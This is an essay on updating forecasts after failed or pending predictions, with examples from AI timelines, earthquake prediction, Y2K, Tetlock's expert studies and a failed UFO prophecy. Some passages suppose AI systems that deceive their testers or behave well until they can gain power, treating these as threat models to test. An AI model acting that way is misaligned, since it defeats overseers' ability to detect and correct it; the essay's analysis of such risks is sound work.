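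A forecaster can also be too slow to revise. The probability that an event will occur by a fixed date should gradually fall while nothing happens. In mid-2022, Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance that the presidents of Russia and Ukraine would meet for peace talks before 2023. With a constant hazard rate and no other news, that should have fallen to 11% by the end of September. Someone who keeps the same probability for "by 2030" through several quiet years needs other evidence to justify it. But the probability that one event will come before another can move either way while neither happens, depending on their hazard rates.

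Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, recommends checking calibration over many questions. Events that a forecaster gives an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time, whether the forecast was her first or her tenth on the question. If her first forecasts are calibrated but her later ones become steadily more underconfident, she is probably updating too slowly. Few questions about AI timelines have been settled, so this test has to use her record on other subjects or on smaller AI milestones.

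Sceptics can also get too much credit when a consensus moves towards them. In Lewis's example, a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% to each of ten events, and one overconfident person gives 99%. Nine of the events happen, so the crowd moves towards him nine times out of ten and he appears to have been ahead of it. But his average Brier score is 0.098 and the crowd's is 0.090, so he is the worse forecaster. Someone who was certain in 2025 that AI would take decades could look just as good after a few years without the predicted developments.

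### Conservation of expected evidence

If a forecaster can predict that her date will recede, it seems that she should move it now. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the relevant principle in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For a hypothesis H and a possible piece of evidence E,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

A forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, the forecaster with two models starts with a 69% chance of arrival by year 10. There is a 40% chance that the event happens in the first three years, which would raise this to 100%, and a 60% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 48%. The average is 0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 48% ≈ 69%, so she has no reason to change her forecast now, even though she knows it is more likely to fall than to rise.

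This rule doesn't hold for medians. If the event happens in the first three years, she will know its date, which on average is about year 1.3. Otherwise her median will be year 10.7. The weighted average is 0.40 × 1.3 + 0.60 × 10.7 ≈ 6.9, about two and a half years later than her present median of 4.5. She should expect her median to move later on average, but this gives her no reason to move it today. The rule does hold for the mean date. Hers is about year 11.1 and will become either 1.3 or 17.7, which average 11.1 with the same weights. But a forecaster who allows any chance that the event will never happen has no finite mean date, so she can't use the mean to check her timeline.

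Yudkowsky has also written that a good Bayesian's beliefs should follow a random walk, and mocked people whose views drift in predictable directions. Lewis objects that the rule constrains only the average change. His example is the 2022 French election, which Emmanuel Macron was 60% likely to win as of that January. The next piece of news was more likely to help Macron than to hurt him. If good news would raise his chances to 63% and bad news would lower them to 54%, good news must be twice as likely, because ⅔ × 63% + ⅓ × 54% = 60%. An observer would often see his chances climb steadily. Lewis is right, and the forecaster with two models is another example.

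The principle rules out counting every outcome in favour of the same theory. Yudkowsky's example is the witch trials, whose logic the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. A woman was judged guilty if she had led a wicked life, and also if she had led a virtuous one, because witches were thought to pretend to be good. A threat model can go wrong in the same way. If catching an AI system deceiving its testers is evidence that AI systems deceive, then finding no deception must be at least some evidence against that theory, unless the testers had no chance of detecting it. This evidence may be much weaker, but it can't count in favour of the theory.

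### Carlsmith on predictable worry

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that many people became more worried about the danger of AI each time a better model came out, even when they had expected it to be about that good. Someone surprised by the model's abilities, or by how many experts were alarmed, has a reason to change their mind, but someone who expected both should already have been worried.

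His example was GPT-6, then hypothetical. Suppose someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Many people in this position would say 10%, because the model is still abstract and they don't feel afraid of it. They could lose money as a result. Someone who now thinks that a scary-smart GPT-6 would mean only a 20% risk will agree that, if the model turns out that way, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 after a catastrophe. If it does and their estimate jumps to 50%, they will have to sell for $30 a ticket they value at $50.

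Carlsmith infers from the same rule that nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability will one day be x times as high. If a person at 1% saw more than a 10% chance of reaching 10%, those cases alone would put their average future probability above 1%. The limit applies equally to pessimists, so someone 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

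He criticised his own forecast on these grounds. In 2021 he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied about 92% confidence that people would survive such AI if it were built. He realised he would be much more frightened than that if he faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

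People with a low estimate of the risk can still expect their worry to rise for a while. Katja Grace, another AI risk researcher, gave the example of a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. There is a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. There is therefore an 80% chance that the passengers will see no sign and should raise their estimate to 10%, even though they will probably survive. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe should likewise expect to become more worried as it approaches. The missing sign justifies a rise from 8% to 10%, but a jump to 50% would need new evidence about the size of the waterfall.

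The example assumes that the passengers can't hear how big the waterfall is until they are close. The main open question in Carlsmith's argument is how far this is true of AI. Years without small deceptions or failed attempts to gain power should reassure people if misaligned systems would show themselves early, but not much if they would behave well until they could win. Carlsmith expects at least some clues, and objects to people who would treat such clues as grounds for concern but not treat their absence as grounds for comfort. He once heard a worried researcher say, offhand, that he would accept empirical arguments for concern "but only a priori arguments for comfort".

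The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that people hold consistent probabilities over everything they might later believe, which nobody does. A person may also become more frightened up close for bad reasons, as someone afraid of flying does on boarding a plane, and then the later estimate should be given no weight. Carlsmith accepts both points. He advises people who find their old number was far too low to say "oops" and move to the right one, even if such a large change makes their earlier self look irrational.

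### Evidence from intermediate steps

Forecasters usually learn more during a quiet period than that the event hasn't happened. The forecaster with two models might also watch for an intermediate milestone, such as continual learning, the ability of an AI to keep learning from its work after release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she gives it an 80% chance of appearing within three years if the fast model is right and a 16% chance if the slow one is.

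After three quiet years, the odds of the fast model to the slow one are 0.4 to 1. If the milestone has appeared, she multiplies them by 80 ÷ 16 = 5, and they become 2 to 1. The fast model's weight rises to 67%, more than at the start, although its main prediction hasn't come true. The median is about year 6.2, which is 3.2 years away, compared with 4.5 years away three years earlier. If the milestone hasn't appeared, the fast model's weight falls to 9% and the median moves later, to about year 14.8. Whether the milestone has appeared changes the median by more than eight years, while the three quiet years alone moved it by about six.

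In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI called Agent-2 is learning continually by January 2027. In a reply to readers at the start of 2026, Kokotajlo guessed that continual learning would be mostly solved by 2029 or 2030, not long before artificial general intelligence. Some Anthropic employees had said it would be satisfactorily solved during 2026. He thought they were probably wrong, but said that if they were right, events would be exactly on track for the scenario rather than a few years behind it.

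The forecaster has to choose the milestone and its probabilities in advance. She can also publish the median date she expects to give after another year without the event. If her median a year later is beyond that date, something other than the passage of time changed it. Changes in real timelines, such as Kokotajlo's, usually reflect a combination of passing time, new evidence and corrections to the model.

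### Learning from survival

For threat models, the event that has not happened is often a catastrophe, and one that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes history misleadingly reassuring, because people can observe only pasts that allowed them to exist. The paper calls the unobservable part of history, where the worst recent catastrophes would be, the *anthropic shadow*.

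Their simplest model has a catastrophe that occurs in a given period with probability P, which humanity then survives with probability Q. Among the cases in which people are still alive to look back, the share with a catastrophe in the past is

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of occurring and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it, the probability that survivors find one in their past is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. Survivors who took that as the true rate would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that risk estimates based on the historical record deserve no confidence for events that would certainly kill everyone.

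In a well-known 1983 argument, Piet Hut and Martin Rees reasoned that particle colliders were unlikely to destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays with far more energy had been striking it and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues replied that observers would find an intact Earth however dangerous such collisions were, since no one would be left to observe a destroyed one.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, answers that survival is still evidence, even if nobody could have observed the alternative. He imagines Jack, who lives on an Earth threatened by supervolcanoes, and Jill, who watches safely from Mars and could have seen life on Earth end. When Jill finds that life there has survived for a very long time, she rightly concludes that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack should reach the same conclusion, because he knows the same facts about Earth's history.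 The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which is not evidence about volcanoes.

Thomas also explains what is wrong with the factor of 5.5. Someone who already knew that P was 50% should expect survivors to find eruptions in only about 9% of past periods. But people who study history must estimate P from the record, and their long survival is strong evidence against a high value. If P were 50%, the chance of surviving one period would be 55%, and the chance of surviving twenty would be less than 1 in 100,000, compared with about 18% if P were 9%. Among survivors, a given number of past eruptions suggests a true rate above the observed one, but survival itself suggests a lower rate, and over a long record the two effects cancel. Ignoring the evidence from survival is *base-rate neglect*, the mistake a doctor makes by interpreting a test result without considering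 how common the disease is.

Thomas finds the same gap in an estimate of natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019). Humanity's 200,000 years of survival favour an extinction rate of 1 in 100 million a year over one of 7 in 100,000 by a factor of about a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that this evidence might be worthless if a species needs that long to produce anyone who can study its past. Thomas replies that their correction takes for granted that humans lived long enough to become observers, which is itself strong evidence of a low rate. Including that evidence restores the original estimate.

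His reply seems convincing, although it depends partly on a disputed view about how to treat one's own existence as evidence. If he is right, the Hut and Rees argument regains most of its force. Either way, the anthropic shadow has little direct bearing on AI. Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with natural disasters, and noted that we can seldom learn much from deep history about dangers that people create. Smaller AI failures also leave plenty of witnesses, so a threat model that predicts them can be tested in the ordinary way.

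A short run of quiet years does little to show whether a risk is small or very small. In the terms of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. A year without catastrophe would have an 89% chance at that hazard and a 99% chance at one ten times lower. After such a year, someone who had thought the two hazards equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 47%. Shifting the odds by a factor of ten would take about 21 quiet years. This gives some support to an argument from six speakers recorded in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, that people grow complacent because no catastrophe has happened yet.

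The hazard may not stay constant for those 21 years either. Gan separates *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, from *step hazard*, the danger of building a stronger one. The risk from state hazard accumulates with every month of use, so months without an incident are evidence that the hazard is low. Step hazard depends on how far developers advance, not on how long they take. If developers paused for a year and nothing went wrong, people would learn something about the danger of the models already in use, but very little about the danger of building the next one.

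## Why models survive failed predictions

Under Bayes' rule, a failed prediction lowers the probability of whatever implied it, but most predictions follow from several assumptions together. Someone who expects AI to automate coding by 2027 may be assuming that a trend in abilities will continue, that companies can get enough chips, and that an AI that does well on tests will also do well at work. If 2027 passes and coding hasn't been automated, at least one of these assumptions was wrong, but the missed date alone doesn't show which.

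The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that a failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which one. An astronomer who tests a theory of gravity by watching a planet also relies on assumptions about her telescope, the bending of light in the atmosphere and the masses of the other planets. These are *auxiliary assumptions*, which a theory needs before it yields a definite prediction. If the planet isn't where she expected, the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but she can't tell which from the observation alone. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever happens, if they change enough of their others. Philosophers call the idea the two share the *Duhem–Quine thesis*.

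Nineteenth-century astronomers faced this problem twice. Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory implied, and Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that no planet lay beyond it. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit was also turning about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than the theory implied. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, close to the Sun, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet they called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Albert Einstein explained Mercury's motion in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier had responded the same way both times, and he could not have known from logic alone that this would work for Uranus and fail for Mercury.

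### Dividing the blame

Probability can be more informative than logic here because people usually trust some of their assumptions more than others. Suppose a forecaster gives a theory a probability of 0.70 and an auxiliary assumption 0.60, and considers them independent. The predicted event would happen if and only if both were true, and it doesn't happen.

| Theory | Assumption | Probability before | Event? | Probability after |
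|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | Yes | 0 |
| True | False | 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 | No | 0.28 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.48 |
| False | True | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | No | 0.18 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.31 |
| False | False | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 | No | 0.12 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.21 |

Her probability for the theory falls from 0.70 to about 0.48, and for the assumption from 0.60 to about 0.31. The assumption, which she trusted less to begin with, falls further. A colleague who started with the two probabilities reversed would blame the theory more, and neither of them would have made a mistake.

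A quicker way to do this calculation is to multiply the theory's odds by the probability that the assumption was false, and the assumption's odds by the probability that the theory was false. The theory's odds were 0.70 to 0.30, or 2.33, so they fall to 2.33 × 0.40 ≈ 0.93, a probability of 0.48. A failed prediction therefore does less to lower the probability of a theory that depends on a doubtful assumption. If the forecaster had given the assumption a probability of 0.95, the same failure would have cut the theory's probability from 0.70 to about 0.10.

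The original forecast limits how far a forecaster can honestly claim after a failure that the assumption had always been doubtful, however tempting that claim is. An event that needs two things to be true can't be more probable than either of them, so a forecaster who announced a 90% chance had to give both the theory and the assumption at least 90%. If she gave each of them 0.95, both fall to about 0.49 when the event fails to happen, but she can't honestly say that she only half believed the assumption beforehand.

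She can settle the matter by checking the assumption directly, which is far more useful than arguing further about the original failure. If the assumption was false, the failed prediction is no evidence against the theory, and the theory's probability returns to 0.70. If it was true, the theory is refuted.

Several failed predictions weaken a theory more than one does, provided each relied on a different assumption. Suppose the theory makes several predictions, each relying on a new assumption with a probability of 0.60, and all of them fail. The theory's probability falls to 0.48 after one failure, 0.27 after two and 0.13 after three. But if every prediction relied on the same assumption, the probability would stay at 0.48, because one false assumption would account for all the failures. A critic may therefore count ten failed predictions where a defender counts one mistake, and they can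 only resolve the dispute by working out which assumptions the predictions shared.

### Repairs that predict something new

In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos described scientists as working in *research programmes*, each with a hard core of ideas they refuse to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions they adjust when a prediction fails. He saw nothing wrong with protecting the core, but he judged the repairs by their results. He called a programme progressive if the repaired theory predicts something new that researchers then find, and degenerating if the repairs only explain away failures.

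Le Verrier's repair for Uranus passes easily, since it showed astronomers where to point a telescope. His repair for Mercury also made a new prediction, but nobody confirmed it. Lakatos's own example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, which had predicted that workers would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrialised country. When living standards rose and the revolution came in Russia, Marxists explained both, but Lakatos thought their explanations had led to no successful new predictions.

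Lakatos's test has no time limit, as his friend and critic Paul Feyerabend pointed out. A programme that looks degenerate may recover, and Lakatos agreed that people can reasonably stay with one that is doing badly, as long as they don't hide its record. People can therefore use the test to rank two repairs to a programme, but not to decide when to abandon it.

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists keep a theory despite its failed predictions until they accept another to replace it. Astronomers knew for more than fifty years before Einstein explained the discrepancy that Mercury's orbit did not match Newton's theory, and hardly any of them gave up the theory.

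Keeping a model after a failed prediction can be consistent with Bayes' rule, because an outcome counts against a theory only to the extent that some rival made it more likely. If a theory gave the outcome a 10% chance and its only rival gave it 1%, the theory should become more credible, even though the outcome was unlikely under both. An unspecified alternative gives the outcome no definite probability, so comparing a theory with it is mostly guesswork. Forecasters have less excuse than physicists for lacking a specific rival, because a simple one is nearly always available, such as a constant hazard rate or the average of past cases.

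### The Parkfield earthquake

In 1985 the US Geological Survey forecast an earthquake of about magnitude 6 at Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of that size had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1985), by William Bakun and Allan Lindh, used this pattern to predict the next one around 1988, and the Survey's forecast gave a 95% chance that it would come before 1993. Scientists installed instruments throughout the area to record the earthquake, but it did not come until 28 September 2004.

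The forecast assumed that the slow movement of the Earth's plates reloads the same stretch of fault after each earthquake until it breaks again. The 95% figure also depended on an assumption about the 1934 earthquake, which came only 12 years after the one before it and 32 years before the next. Bakun and Lindh treated it as an exception that had come about ten years early, and without it the series looked almost evenly spaced. If they had instead fitted a bell curve to all five intervals, the chance of an earthquake between April 1985 and January 1993 would have been roughly 60%, and a miss would have been unremarkable.

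A model with a constant hazard rate, which was available from the start, would have done better still. If earthquakes occur once every 22 years on average, and the chance of one doesn't depend on when the last one happened, the probability of none between April 1985 and January 1993 is about 70%. The official forecast implied a probability of 5%. The absence of an earthquake therefore favoured the constant-rate model by about 14 to 1.

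To repair the model, seismologists also proposed that two earthquakes in 1983 near the town of Coalinga, about 25 kilometres from Parkfield, may have taken stress off the Parkfield fault. Toda and Stein calculated the effect in *Response of the San Andreas Fault to the 1983 Coalinga–Nuñez Earthquakes* (2002). They had evidence apart from the missing earthquake, since small tremors and the slow creep of the fault had both decreased around Parkfield after 1983. But they calculated that the effect had worn off by about 1991, and noted that it might explain why the earthquake didn't happen in the 1980s but not why it still hadn't happened in the 1990s.

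Toda and Stein then gave a 58% chance of a Parkfield earthquake between 2001 and 2011, and one occurred in the fourth year. Lakatos would count that as a small success. The constant hazard rate gives about 37% for the same ten years, so the earthquake favoured their model over the constant rate by only 1.6 to 1.

In *Testing Time-Predictable Earthquake Recurrence by Direct Measurement of Strain Accumulation and Release*, Murray and Segall (2002) directly tested the assumption that a fault breaks as soon as it regains the strain released in its last earthquake. They used measurements of ground movement to estimate when the fault had regained the strain it released in 1966. If the assumption were right, the next earthquake should have come by 1987. It came in 2004, two years after they had found the assumption to be faulty.

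The 2004 earthquake was about as strong as forecast and broke the same stretch of fault. But Bakun and colleagues reported in *Implications for Prediction and Hazard Assessment from the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (2005) that the break started at the opposite end from those of 1934 and 1966 and ran in the opposite direction. It also came without the foreshock that had preceded both of them by 17 minutes, and the instruments recorded no clear warning. Seismologists had been right about the place and the size, but the earthquake came eleven years late and without the warning they had hoped for.

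### Disasters that people may have prevented

A predicted disaster may also fail to occur because people believed the prediction and acted on it. The forecaster's theory can then be entirely right, even though the forecast wrongly assumed that everyone would carry on as before.

The best-known dispute of this kind is about the year 2000 computer bug. Many programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 looked the same as 1900, and people predicted failures in banking, power supply and transport on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent probably hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong. The programmers who had done the repairs credited their work, while sceptics said the danger had never been serious.

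The Australian economist John Quiggin made the sceptics' case in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), pointing out that countries and organisations that had prepared late or very little also had few problems. Italy and Russia are the usual examples. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries depended less on old software and benefited from corrected products that others had paid for. The bug was real. Shop terminals had rejected credit cards with a 2000 expiry date well before the deadline, and in early 2000 a computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them incorrect Down's syndrome screening results.

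A calculation with invented numbers shows why it is right to compare places that took precautions with places that did not. Suppose a threat has a 50% chance of being real and that, if it is real, precautions have an 80% chance of stopping it. If the places that took precautions have no trouble, the probability that the threat was real falls only to 44%, because precautions would probably have stopped a real threat. Suppose also that a real threat would have a 90% chance of causing visible trouble in places that took no precautions. If those places have no visible trouble either, the probability falls to about 7%.

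For the year 2000 bug, this suggests that the repairs prevented many ordinary failures, but that the predictions of general collapse would probably have been wrong even without them. The defenders are right that unprepared countries were not independent of prepared ones, so the evidence is weaker than the calculation assumes. But if those predictions had been correct, power and transport should still have collapsed somewhere.

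A claim that a predicted harm was prevented is more convincing when the people making it can show what they prevented. Programmers working on the Y2K bug could set a test machine's clock forward to 2000 and watch the unrepaired software fail. An AI developer that credits its safeguards with preventing some harm could likewise count the attempts they blocked, or test the same model without them. Without such records or tests, the claim may be true, but there is little evidence for it.

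### What political experts said when they were wrong

Earthquake scientists had to publish repairs to their models where others could check them, but most experts can make such repairs in conversation. Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and asked many of them afterwards what they made of the results. *Expert Political Judgment* describes the basic method. The experts rated how likely each of three outcomes was from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. The outcomes might be, for example, that a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain at the next election.

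In some of his forecasting exercises, Tetlock asked experts how likely an outcome was if their own view was right, and how likely it was if the strongest rival view was right. He used their answers to work out how much they ought to change their minds. Suppose an expert is 70% sure of her own view and gives the rival view the other 30%. She says the outcome has an 80% chance if she is right and a 20% chance if the rival view is right. These estimates commit her to lowering her confidence in her own view to about 37% if the outcome doesn't occur. Tetlock called such commitments reputational bets.

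The experts made mistakes both in their forecasts and in revising their views afterwards. The expert in the example should have given the outcome a 62% chance, because she might be mistaken about the whole situation. According to a summary of Tetlock's book by the investment research firm CXO Advisory, experts generally forecast as though their own view were certainly correct, which here would mean saying 80%. Those who said they were 80% confident were right only about half the time. When they were wrong, most of them changed their views much less than their own earlier answers required.

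*Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, a chapter by Tetlock, examines how experts used "belief-system defenses" after a forecast failed and how well these protected their confidence. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, lists seven. Every one of them is sometimes true, which is why they work so well:

| Defence | When it is a good one |
|---|---|
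| The conditions for my forecast weren't met | The forecaster stated the conditions beforehand |
| Something from outside interfered | The shock was large, and the theory never claimed to cover it |
| It almost happened | A record shows how close it came |
| Only the timing was off | The steps leading up to the event are appearing in order |
| Politics is too unpredictable | The forecaster had given modest probabilities |
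| I made the right mistake | The opposite mistake would have cost far more |
| Something unlikely happened to happen | The forecaster's other probabilities have held up |

"It almost happened" was one of the most popular excuses for a failed forecast. Some experts had expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union, and they could say that the hardliners' August 1991 coup had nearly succeeded. Others had expected Quebec to leave Canada, and the separatists lost the 1995 referendum by 49.4% to 50.6%. The Quebec experts had the better excuse, because the official count showed how close the vote was, while the Soviet near miss depended on imagining more determined plotters.

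Experts applied this defense very unevenly, however. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports that they commonly asked for credit when their own predictions had nearly come true, but almost none offered to forgive others on the same grounds. If the closeness of the Quebec vote excuses those who expected Canada to break up, it should also take some of the credit from those who were sure it wouldn't.

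People who warn of dangers often defend a failed forecast by saying "I made the right mistake", since they may prefer a false alarm to a missed disaster. That preference can justify expensive precautions against a 10% chance of catastrophe, but not stating the chance as 60%. Tetlock still took the defence seriously enough to adjust his scoring for it, and he also adjusted for near misses. He mainly compared *hedgehogs*, who explain most things with one big idea, with *foxes*, who combine many smaller ones. Foxes forecast better and changed their minds more after a failure, and Collins notes that none of the adjustments closed the gap between the two groups.

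Counting how often experts used each defence would miss those who didn't think they needed one because they believed they had been right. Many remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. Collins also observes that experts who began the study confident in their abilities sounded sceptical of forecasting in general by the end. Their scepticism would be more persuasive if they had expressed it before seeing their scores.

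### The flood that never came

Many people learned from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that believers grow more fervent when a prophecy fails. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that aliens had warned her of a flood that would devastate North America on 21 December, and that they would rescue her followers in flying saucers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, posing as believers. They reported that after no saucer came, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Her followers, who had been avoiding reporters, then began telephoning them.

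Festinger explained this with what became the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, which holds that people find it unpleasant to have beliefs that clash with each other or with their actions, and try to reduce the clash. Admitting the error would have been painful for followers who had given up jobs and reputations, so they tried to win converts to make the belief seem less foolish. The three psychologists expected this only when believers were deeply convinced, had taken steps that were hard to undo, held a belief that events could refute, saw it refuted, and had fellow believers around them.

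*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines of the time, and finds that much of the story was false. The theory needed recruiting to increase sharply after the prophecy failed, but the group had already been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's leading follower, sent a warning to editors in August 1954. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of them published it, but *Roundhouse* magazine printed it in September. The researchers' notes from before the predicted date of the flood describe followers "working, pounding, and forcing" to persuade five visiting teenagers that they were among the saved.

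The book also interpreted similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the book included this in its account of a group with little interest in converts. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive at an earlier predicted time, she spent an hour and a half explaining them to an air force sergeant, and the book presented this as an example of energetic recruiting.

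Riecken influenced the group he was observing. Martin had declared him "the favorite son of the Most God", and the group waited for his messages. On the night of the failure, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and, when Riecken asked for help with his doubts, gave a long speech about having sacrificed too much to stop believing. Riecken went back inside and announced that his faith had returned. Martin brightened and started writing the message about the cancelled flood. The book's best evidence of belief surviving refutation therefore came from people responding to a researcher's performance. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the authors and their paid observers made up about a third of the group.

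The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later taught new followers under another name, and the 24 volumes of her teachings contain no defense of the 1954 prediction or of the message that explained away its failure. Kelly accepts that, for up to several days, members acted as if they still believed. Most of his evidence falls short of proving his strongest accusation, that the researchers knew their main claims were false. The notes show that they interfered and left things out, but they could have done both while believing their theory.

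Scholars who defend Festinger mostly defend his theory, not the case study. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that the study had ethical problems, but that Kelly focused too much on recruiting and too little on how the leaders' commitment to UFOs had deepened afterwards. Kelly replies that the belief that failed was the prediction of a flood. Festinger's own historical example was the Millerites, who expected Christ to return in 1844, and he never suggested that they should have given up Christianity when he didn't. By the same standard, Martin could go on believing in aliens.

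The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defend cognitive dissonance theory more broadly in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They point out that the theory never implied that belief always grows stronger after a refutation, or stays stronger for long, and that thousands of experiments have tested it since. In one from 1975, Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God afterwards believed in his divinity more strongly. They also dispute the importance of a large 2024 replication in which students wrote essays in favour of higher tuition fees. The students' opinions moved towards what they had written, as the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts a larger shift when researchers stress that writing is voluntary, and the replication did not find one.

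The Harmon-Joneses reply that even students in the low-choice group felt fairly free to refuse, and that two later analyses found more change among students who felt freer. This auxiliary assumption is reasonable and has some evidence behind it, although how free students felt is a weaker guide than random assignment. They also object that the effect had appeared in only one of the two original studies from 1983. But if that experiment was too unreliable to be worth repeating, it was also poor evidence for the theory. Dissonance remains a plausible account of some of what people do after a failure, whether or not Martin's group counts as evidence for it.

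Researchers disagree about whether groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, complained that other researchers couldn't reproduce Festinger's result, but he thought that groups seldom fell apart, because the prophecy was only one part of a larger set of beliefs and friendships. They might set a new date, blame some outside force or, most often in the long run, decide that the event had happened invisibly. Dawson (1999) also concluded that many groups survive, and proposed studying all the ways they manage dissonance instead of concentrating on recruiting. Kelly objects that groups that survive are easier to find and study than groups that disappear. By Kelly's count, two of the five groups Melton listed as survivors broke up at once, one lost most of its strength, and the fate of another can't be checked.

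Melton's categories also complicate Kelly's account of Martin. In 1955, Laughead suggested that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly treats this as backing down, but it is also a clear example of deciding that a prophecy came true invisibly. A believer who says this has given up the prediction that others could check but can still claim that it wasn't wrong.

Melton's history of the English prophet Joanna Southcott shows why such repairs last. In 1814, aged 64, she announced that she would give birth to a divine child named Shiloh. No child appeared, and she died soon afterwards. Her follower George Turner explained that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and predicted that he would return in 1820. When Shiloh did not return, Turner lost his standing to John Wroe, who taught that Shiloh would come back after a period of testing of unspecified length. Turner's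 repair was better by Lakatos's standard because it included a new prediction that could fail, but Wroe's was better for keeping a movement together. A model may therefore survive many failed predictions because its defenders stop making definite ones.

### Telling persistence from evasion

People who keep a model after a failed prediction may be right to do so, whether it is a timeline or an account of how AI could come to pursue unintended goals or help someone do harm. Outsiders can't see their motives, but they can ask about the repair:

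- Did anyone name the assumption before the deadline? Bakun and Lindh had stated in print how they treated the 1934 earthquake, so critics could find the weak point. Someone who discovers an assumption only once it is needed may still be right, but should not claim to have doubted it all along.
- Is there evidence against the assumption besides the failure itself? Galle saw Neptune through a telescope. If the only sign that an assumption was false is that the prediction needed it to be, the blame should follow the prior probabilities and go no further.
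- What does the repaired model rule out, and by when? "Shiloh will return in 1820" is a worse thing to have said than "Shiloh will return", if the aim is never to be wrong.
- Would the forecaster accept the same excuse from an opponent? Anyone who wants credit for a near miss should also take some away from forecasters who were nearly wrong, and from themselves when they have been lucky.
- How many separate repairs has the model needed? One false assumption can account for ten failures. Ten failures with ten different explanations should leave very little of the original confidence.
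- What would a dull rival have said? If an average of past cases would have predicted the same events better, the model's defenders need a reason for using anything else.

A model can do badly on these questions and still be worth studying. A threat model whose probability has fallen from 70% to 13% is probably wrong, but if it describes a catastrophe, a 13% chance is far too high to ignore. Its supporters can reasonably keep working on it, as long as they tell their funders and the people who act on their advice that the probability is now 13%.

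## Repairing quantitative timeline models

Many timeline forecasts come from a model that turns assumptions about AI progress into a date. The simplest kind needs three numbers: how capable AI is now, how fast its capability grows, and how capable it must become. If capability grows by the same factor every year,

years until arrival = log(threshold ÷ present level) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every six months. Suppose also that a company could hand all its coding to an AI that can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. Getting from 1 hour to 160 takes about 7.3 doublings, so the company could hand over its coding in about 44 months.

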